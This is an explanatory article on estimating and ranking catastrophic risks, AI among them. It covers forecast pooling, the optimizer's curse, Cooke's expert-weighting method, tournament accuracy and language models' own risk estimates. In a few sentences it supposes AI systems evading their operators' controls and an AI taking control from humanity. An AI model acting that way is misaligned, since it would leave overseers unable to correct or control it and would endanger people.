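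If the categories don't overlap, a hazard that accounts for more than half of the risk must rank first. So at least half of the experts put AI first in the rapid scenario. With a 30% share, AI would rank first if four other hazards split the rest equally, but second if nuclear war alone accounted for 40%. The superforecasters' median forecasts in 2022 were close to the second case, with AI at 24% of the total risk of catastrophe and nuclear weapons at 44%.

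### Why the rows and shares don't add up

Dividing 10% by 15% also gives 67%, so it may seem that the researchers could have skipped the individual answers. That would have been unsafe. Here are three hypothetical experts whose median answers match LEAP's:

| Expert | AI-related catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| C | 14% | 15% | 93% |
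| **Median** | **10%** | **15%** | **40%** |

The median for AI comes from expert B and the median total from expert C, so dividing one by the other mixes two people's opinions and gives a share that none of the three experts holds. The 24% and 44% above are rough because they also divide one median by another. The two methods agree in LEAP's rapid scenario because of how those experts answered, and they may not agree elsewhere.

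The median forecasts for individual hazards don't have to add up to the median forecast for their combined risk. Suppose each of three forecasters gives a different hazard a 3% chance and the other two 0.1% each. Every forecaster's total is about 3.2%, but each hazard's median is 0.1%, and those medians sum to 0.3%.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.01% from engineered pathogens, 0.0018% from natural pathogens and 0.0043% from other natural causes. These sum to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1%. AI therefore accounts for 81% of the sum but only 38% of the separate estimate. Some of the gap may come from dangers outside these five categories, but we can't tell how much from the medians.

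The mismatch can also run the other way among the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The AI experts' 12% for AI and the nuclear experts' 8% for nuclear weapons already add up to 20%, which leaves nothing for pandemics. This doesn't mean any individual was inconsistent, because the figure for each risk came from specialists in that risk, while the total came from all the specialists together.

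### A pandemic that belongs in two rows

The hazards being ranked overlap, as the categories did in the Delphi study of AI risks. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, for example, would also be an AI catastrophe. The tournament's participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people, so the tournament's AI category overlaps with the two hazards that people most often compare with AI.

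Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 2% from AI without a pandemic, 1.5% from pandemics without AI, and 1% from pandemics that AI helps to cause.

| Where the shared 1% goes | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 3% | 1.5% |
| Pandemics only | 2% | 2.5% |
| Both | 3% | 2.5% |

AI and pandemics swap places between the rows of this table, even though the underlying risks are the same in every row. Counting the shared risk under both headings makes the two add up to 5.5%, but the combined risk is only 4.5%.

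LEAP's experts disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Those who attributed most of it to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave AI a smaller share treated the other hazards as substantial dangers in their own right. Some of the rise in AI's share, from 30% in the slow scenario to 67% in the rapid one, may therefore come from relabelling pandemics and wars as AI risks, since more of them would involve AI if progress were rapid. The total risk probably rises too. The slow scenario's median for AI by 2100 is 2%, and dividing that by 30% suggests a total of around 7%, compared with 15% in the rapid scenario. This again divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide.

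For a funder, the shared risk matters more than the heading it is counted under. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and safeguards on AI models would both reduce the 1% in the example. A funder who pays only for work under the heading with the higher estimate could miss the cheaper way to reduce it.

### What the estimates rest on

The rows also differ in their evidence. Beard and colleagues list the methods that researchers have used for each hazard, including these:

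| Hazard | Methods in the literature they reviewed |
|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Extrapolation from past events, large scientific models, individual opinion |
| Pandemics | Extrapolation from past events, large scientific models, structured questioning of experts |
| Nuclear war | Extrapolation from past events, fault trees, individual opinion, surveys, structured questioning of experts |
| AI | Fault trees, surveys |

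A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it, with a probability for each. Analysts can base some of those probabilities on past false alarms and crises for nuclear war, but for AI the probabilities are opinions, like the survey answers.

We can't conclude that the asteroid row is sound or that the AI row is worthless. Beard and colleagues rate large scientific models high for rigour, opinion surveys medium, and extrapolation from past events low. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their results still differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

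Historical records can mislead even when researchers read them correctly. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a given century, and someone with only that century's record would underestimate the risk. Counting near misses helps reduce this error. Nobody can find a past extinction of humanity in the record either, however likely one was, because nobody would be here to look. Researchers call this an anthropic shadow.

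The nuclear row lies between the other two. The tournament's forecasters had almost 80 years of experience but couldn't agree on what to count. The most common base rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Other forecasters counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

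Baum's point that a probability depends on how bad an event must be to count also affects the asteroid row. Writing for GCRI, the institute he directs, he adds that most of the studies in Beard and colleagues' review estimate how often an event happens, not the chance that it would be severe enough to end civilisation. Beard and colleagues set the threshold for an existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation, so most of these studies don't measure the risk the review is about. Astronomers can calculate how often a large asteroid hits, but estimating how well societies would cope afterwards relies more on judgment. Several disasters together could also cross a threshold that none would cross alone, and a list with one row per hazard has no obvious place for such combinations.

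Baum also notes that the methods Beard and colleagues rate highest for quality are the hardest to use. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, they accept that trade-off but argue that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. Many of the improvements they had proposed take little effort, such as setting out one's reasoning and stating how uncertain one is. They had also recommended the Delphi method for AI. Saeri and colleagues have since used it to compare AI risks with one another, but not with nuclear war or pandemics.

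Better evidence makes a risk estimate less likely to be far from the truth, but it doesn't mean the risk is higher or lower. The added accuracy affects the ranking in a way that isn't obvious.

### The optimizer's curse

If a researcher estimates the danger of three equally dangerous hazards, each with some random error, the highest estimate will usually be the one with the largest upward error. It will therefore tend to be too high even if the researcher has no bias. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on business decisions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses it to explain why the checkout queue that looks fastest tends to disappoint.

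Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. They gave each estimate an error with a standard deviation of 1 and varied the gap between the options' true values. The original results understated the disappointment, which is how far the chosen option's true value falls below its estimate on average. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures. These apply to hazards if one unit represents a factor of ten, so that each estimate is typically ten times too high or too low.

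| True gap between one hazard and the next | Chance that the largest hazard gets the highest estimate | Typical exaggeration of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7 times |
| Factor of 4 | 59% | 5 times |
| Factor of 10 | 73% | 3.5 times |
| Factor of 100 | 92% | 1.6 times |

Errors of this size are plausible for AI, because the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the tournament ranged from 0.25% to 12%. With such errors, a ranking can reliably separate AI from asteroids, but it is little help in ordering risks that differ by a factor of four or five, roughly AI's lead over nuclear weapons in the tournament.

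AI's lead in several surveys is some evidence that its high rank isn't just luck. If one panel ranks AI first and a fresh panel does too, the curse doesn't affect the second result in the same way, because nobody singled out AI on the basis of errors in the second panel's estimates. But this only helps if the panels make separate errors, and the 2008 conference, Ord and the 2022 tournament may share errors because they drew on much the same literature.

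The remedy is to pull every estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and the least reliable ones furthest. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, this can change the estimates' order as well as their size, because a lower but more accurate estimate may overtake a higher one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a separate paper that used the same kind of Bayesian analysis and was published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

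### A worked example

Suppose a minister has two estimates of catastrophic risk this century, 10% for AI and 3% for nuclear war. Before she saw them, her best guess for any such risk was 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten. She thinks the AI estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten and the nuclear one by a factor of about three.

Base-10 logarithms turn these factors into distances. Her starting guess of 0.1% becomes −3, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The AI estimate becomes −1, with an error of 1, and the nuclear estimate −1.52, with an error of 0.5. If the errors are bell-shaped, Bayes' rule weights each figure by one divided by its spread squared.

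For AI, the starting guess and the estimate both have a weight of 1, so the result is −2, halfway between −3 and −1, which is 1%. For nuclear war, the estimate has a weight of 4 against 1 for the starting guess, so the result is (−3 + 4 × −1.52)/5, or about −1.82, which is 1.5%.

| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 3% |
| Median after adjustment | 1% | 1.5% |
| Mean after adjustment | 3.8% | 2.6% |
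| 95% range after adjustment | 0.04–24% | 0.2–11% |

The AI figure started at more than three times the nuclear figure and is now below it, at least by the median. The minister reversed the order just by allowing for how far each estimate might be from the truth, without learning anything new about either hazard.

The result depends on her assumptions. AI would keep its lead if she thought its estimate was wrong by a factor of less than about seven. It would also stay ahead if her starting guess had been 1%, since the adjusted medians would then be 3.2% for AI and 2.4% for nuclear war. Critics of numerical estimates can fairly object that nobody can measure these errors for AI, and that the adjustment replaces one guess with several.

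Defenders of the original figures can reply that a credence of 10% already allows for thin evidence, so adjusting it again would count the same doubt twice. The minister's calculation makes much more sense if she regards 10% as a noisy estimate of the risk than if she regards it as a careful person's final opinion. Survey answers are probably a mixture of both.

### Best guess or expected loss

The means in the table put AI back in first place. In a distribution of this shape, the mean is the median multiplied by 10 to the power of 1.15*s*², where *s* is the remaining spread in powers of ten. That spread squared is 0.5 for AI and 0.2 for nuclear war, so the mean is 3.8 times the median for AI but only 1.7 times for nuclear war. (The AI curve has a small tail above 100%, which is impossible. Cutting it off at 100% lowers AI's mean to 3.6% and doesn't affect the order.)

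The median and the mean suit different decisions. If the minister had to bet on which risk is larger, she should choose nuclear war, which has about a 59% probability of being larger. If she can fund only one programme, and either would cut its risk by a tenth, she should choose AI, because that would remove 0.38 percentage points of risk on average, against 0.26 for nuclear war. When two outcomes are equally bad, the expected loss depends on the mean, and the chance that a risk is very large raises its mean even if the risk is probably small.

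The less reliable the AI estimate is, the closer AI's median falls to the minister's starting guess, but the range stays wide, which keeps the mean up. A sceptic and a worried expert could accept every number in the example and still rank the hazards differently, if the sceptic goes by the most likely order and the expert by expected deaths.

Ranking by expected loss also relies on the high end of the curve, which is the hardest part to check. More than half of AI's mean comes from the 8% chance that its true risk is above 10%. If the minister decided that neither risk could exceed 10%, both means would fall to a little under 2.4%, and AI and nuclear war would be nearly tied.

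## Whether pooling makes forecasts of catastrophe more accurate

The minister's ranking depended on how far each estimate might be from the truth. People pool forecasts largely to reduce that error. This usually works for ordinary quantities, and we can show why with simple algebra.

### What averaging guarantees

Two forecasters estimate how many countries will sign a treaty. One says 6, the other says 12, and 10 countries sign. The forecasters miss by 4 and 2, so their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The average of their forecasts is 9, which misses by 1, so its squared error is 1. Averaging the forecasts reduces the squared error from 10 to 1, and that reduction of 9 equals the square of each forecast's distance from the average, which is 3.

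This isn't a coincidence. Call the forecasters' errors *x* and *y*, so that the error of the average is (*x* + *y*)/2. The gain from averaging is then

(*x*² + *y*²)/2 − ((*x* + *y*)/2)² = (*x*² − 2*xy* + *y*²)/4 = ((*x* − *y*)/2)²

Whatever the outcome, *x* − *y* is the gap between the two forecasts, so the gain is the square of half that gap and can't be negative. With more forecasters, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread. The answers of the five AI experts in the discussion of pooling rules have a variance of 0.05, so the mean's Brier penalty is 0.05 lower than their average penalty whether or not extinction occurs.

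The average forecast is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, which may still be badly. If the forecasts had been 12 and 18, averaging would again have cut the squared error by 9, from 34 to 25. But the average, 15, would have been 5 too high, while the first forecast alone would have been only 2 too high. The errors couldn't have cancelled because both forecasts were too high. The median, which most AI surveys report, doesn't have even this guarantee. If three people give an event 0%, 0% and 100% and it happens, the median's squared error is 1, while the average of their squared errors is two-thirds.

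### Errors that everyone shares

Statisticians measure how far experts' errors overlap with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If each expert's error has variance σ², the error in the average of *n* experts has variance

σ²/*n* + *ρ*σ²(*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the errors and dividing by *n*². The square has *n* terms that multiply an expert's error by itself, which average σ², and *n*(*n* − 1) terms that multiply the errors of two different experts, which average *ρ*σ². As the panel grows, σ²/*n* shrinks towards zero but the rest approaches *ρ*σ², so adding experts cannot bring the total below *ρ*σ².

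If the correlation between experts is 0.5, the average of a thousand experts' forecasts has variance 0.5005σ², almost the same as the 0.5σ² for two independent experts. The table shows how many independent experts would give the same variance as a panel at different correlations.

| Experts on the panel | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
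| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if half the variance in each expert's error came from something they had all read and half from the expert's own reasoning. Averaging the forecasts removes only the half that comes from individual reasoning. The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If a whole profession tends to err in the same direction, that bias adds to the error the formula gives.

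Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors about extinction are, because nobody has seen the errors. The correlation may be low in more technical fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) cites research on older panels in which very few experts showed large error correlations between questions. Those experts estimated things like pollution and disease and had their own data to consult, whereas people who estimate AI risk mostly consult the same arguments.

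Recruitment can also bias a pooled estimate. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. If so, recruiting more volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### The tournament forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. The resolved questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but none concerned an extinction.

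Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and domain experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

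Pooling did not rescue the forecasts about AI. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
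| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

No weighted average of the two groups' Olympiad forecasts could have exceeded 8.6%. Both groups had erred in the same direction, as in the treaty example, where both forecasts were too high.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may partly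 explain why the two groups tied overall.

### Underestimating AI since 2022

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after the tournament. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

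Some of the largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These forecasters included AI systems, which now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but have also underestimated AI progress year after year, so adding them to the panel would not have fixed the error.

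Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Raising every forecast to correct for the usual underestimate would have improved the Cybench forecast but made the FrontierMath forecast worse.

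Todd's scoring is also informal. Todd chose the forecasts to compare, was one of the forecasters, and sits on the LEAP expert panel. But the same group did better on AI in this scoring as in the tournament, and the error in the mathematics forecasts is too large to depend on the choice of examples.

### Whether to trust the experts more on extinction

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but that may not justify giving more weight to their 3% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

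To calculate the size of the effect, we first average the two medians with equal weights, which gives 1.7%. We then multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened and rescale the weights, as in the horse-racing example.

| Results used to set the weights | Experts' weight | Pooled chance of extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.7% |
| Mathematical Olympiad only | 79% | 2.4% |
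| All four, treated as independent | 98% | 3.0% |

The 98% is much too high because all four results depended on the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, which makes them closer to one test than to four. Extra questions, like extra experts, add less information when they are correlated. But even this extreme weighting less than doubles the pooled figure, because the 3% already contributes most of the simple average of 3% and 0.38%.

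It is less clear whether results like these should affect the weights at all. A forecast of extinction from AI depends on how capable AI will become, whether capable AI would kill everyone, and whether people would stop it. Benchmarks test only the forecaster's view about capability. Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but Todd notes that they were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now. The experts might simply be more inclined to expect technology to advance quickly, which was a mistake on hydrogen and carbon capture.

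The tournament's data give no evidence that accuracy on short-run questions carries over to forecasts of distant risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that past accuracy becomes the best predictor of later accuracy as results accumulate, and that it yields useful weights for pooling forecasts. But those weights apply to similar questions, and extending them to distant events that are resolved differently is still an open problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

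A correlation near zero could mean that short-range forecasting skill is unrelated to skill at judging extinction risk, or only that 38 questions, many of them easy to answer by extending a trend, were too few to identify the skilled forecasters. Either way, neither group can cite its record as evidence that its estimate (0.38% for the superforecasters, 3% for the experts) is the better one.

It makes more sense to revise the part of each forecast that the evidence bears on than to reweight the groups, which ignores why each person chose their number. A superforecaster who said 0.38% because she thought very capable AI was a long way off should now raise her estimate. Another may have given the same figure because she expected governments to react in time, and benchmark scores give her much less reason to change hers.

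### Cooke's method

Some researchers test experts on the subject itself rather than relying on their general track records. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known procedure for this in the 1980s. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

Each expert answers the questions of real interest along with about ten test questions from the same field. The expert doesn't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that she thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

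If an expert's judgment is good, about nine in ten true values should fall between her low and high figures. On ten questions, a good expert would have three or more misses through bad luck about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%. Her accuracy score is a probability of this kind that also takes account of how the true values fall around her middle figures. A low score means that a good expert would rarely do so badly through bad luck alone.

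The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the others' distributions. Accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands or more, while scores for narrowness vary by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

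In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species had done to fishing and other uses of the Great Lakes. Their accuracy scores on test questions ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the weighted pool counted only two of them. That pool scored 0.93 for accuracy, while an equally weighted pool of all nine scored 0.04. The two pools' middle estimates of the damage were similar, but the equally weighted pool's ranges were on average 34% wider.

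These scores overstate how well the method works, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the pools on the rest. The pool with these weights beat the equally weighted pool in 26 of 33 studies. In a later analysis of 49 studies with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that it did so in 42. It performed better because its ranges were narrower. On accuracy alone it did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for the equally weighted pool.

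Cooke co-wrote both of these assessments, and other researchers have been less impressed. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 older studies, which could be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that both used a test biased against the method, because leaving out one question at a time shifts weight towards the experts who did worst on the missing question.

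Stronger evidence shows that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not produce differences as large as those between the real experts. Most experts did badly, with only 87 of about 320 in the 33 studies getting an accuracy score above 0.05. Asking colleagues whom to trust is a poor way to identify the better experts, because their ratings tend to follow experience and publications, which don't correlate with performance on the test questions.

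Picking good forecasters can matter more than having many of them. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs trailed a team of professional forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 programs trailed by 12.08.

### Test questions for extinction

Cooke's method needs test questions close to the real ones, because experts' performance on general knowledge questions doesn't predict their performance within their field. The Great Lakes study could meet this requirement by testing experts on fish catches and fishing trips in 2006, for which official figures came out later, and then asking about the same quantities in 2025.

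There is no comparable set of test questions about extinction. Researchers could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores, but that would test their knowledge of AI progress. Asking how often AI systems will evade their operators' controls would be closer, but an expert might predict small failures well and still misjudge whether a large one would be fatal. Colson and Cooke warn that if the people who use the results don't accept that the test questions are relevant, they will reject the weights too. A sceptic and a worried expert would probably disagree about the test questions for the same reasons they disagree about extinction.

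Small probabilities are also hard to check against outcomes. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of a series of unrelated events, and none of them happens. It takes about 300 such events before her forecasts look too high at the usual 5% level, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For an expert who gives 0.1% each time, it takes about 3,000. Ten test questions therefore can't distinguish these two experts.

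Colson and Cooke add that expert judgment is best suited to questions like how toxic a new substance is to humans, which researchers could measure in principle and may have animal data on. They consider it unsuitable where a field has no relevant science or measurements, and give the behaviour of a god as an example. Extinction from AI lies somewhere between the two, because engineers can study AI systems but have no measurements of systems far more capable than people.

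### 241 models that agree

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the models nearly agreed on the risk.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
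| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

If the models were independent and unbiased, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 241), and the true risk would almost certainly lie between 9.6% and 10.8%.

Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgments. They plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, including published expert polls, shaped by how developers train models to behave. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations, and more of the answers may have relied on them without a mention.

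If all 241 models had learned from the same mistaken source, their answers would shift together and the standard deviation would still be 4.6 points, so the narrow spread doesn't rule out a shared error. It does mean that averaging improves accuracy very little. By the formula for averaging, the mean's Brier penalty is only 0.002 below the models' average penalty, compared with 0.053 for the researchers. The researchers gain more from averaging because they disagree more, which doesn't mean that their mean is more accurate than the models' mean.

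Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: 13.2% for a typical model at the expensive end, compared with 7.0% at the cheap end. Models also widened their ranges upwards when they reasoned for longer, although their best guesses barely changed. More capable models might understand something about the danger that others miss, or they might have absorbed more of the writing by worried experts.

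Newer models agree more closely than older ones, but their estimates are no higher on average. The growing agreement may only mean that developers increasingly use the same data and similar training methods, not that the estimates are becoming more accurate. Kauk suggests testing whether the 10% figure holds when developers withhold published estimates from a model's training data. If it did, copying those estimates could not explain the agreement, though the model would still have learned from human arguments about AI.

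Human experts also read published estimates and one another's essays. Nobody can withhold those from a researcher who has worked in the field for years, but a survey could ask respondents which estimates they had already seen. If respondents who had seen none gave similar answers to the rest, the agreement would be stronger evidence that the estimates are accurate.

### Evidence that could arrive before a catastrophe

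Waiting to see whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 would hardly test the estimates. The experts put the chance at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, so they gave 97% and 99.62% to no AI extinction. If none occurs, a reader who began by giving the two groups equal weight would end up giving the experts 49.3% and the superforecasters 50.7%. The same outcome would count heavily against someone who had said 90%.

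The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 should be more useful. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who don't. If the most accurate superforecasters and experts had similar estimates of extinction risk, that would be the first real support from a track record for a particular range. Another near-zero correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates, with many more resolved questions, would suggest that forecasting skill doesn't carry over to extinction.

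Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. A single forecast like that is a weak test of accuracy, but a panel could forecast how many AI incidents of each size will occur every year. If its pooled forecasts were consistently five times too high for incidents that kill ten people, its figure for extinction would deserve less trust. Accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence in favour of that figure, because an AI might take control from humanity without causing smaller incidents first.

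Splitting a forecast of catastrophe into steps makes more of it testable. Nuclear engineers have used fault trees to do this for reactor accidents since the 1970s. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers can list a reactor's likely failures in advance, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. They also describe models that researchers can update with benchmark results, incidents and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. Panels could then check their probabilities for the early steps, even if the last step, from loss of control to extinction, stayed a matter of opinion.

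Games could test whether pooling works at small probabilities. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study how well AI systems forecast the effects of a decision. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. They could ask a panel for the chance that a civilisation collapses, pool the answers under several rules, and run the game 10,000 times to see which rule came closest to the observed frequency. This would provide evidence on rare events, which the Metaculus comparison of pooling rules couldn't. A pooling rule that failed in the game would be hard to defend for AI risk, but success would be weaker evidence because the players know how the game works.
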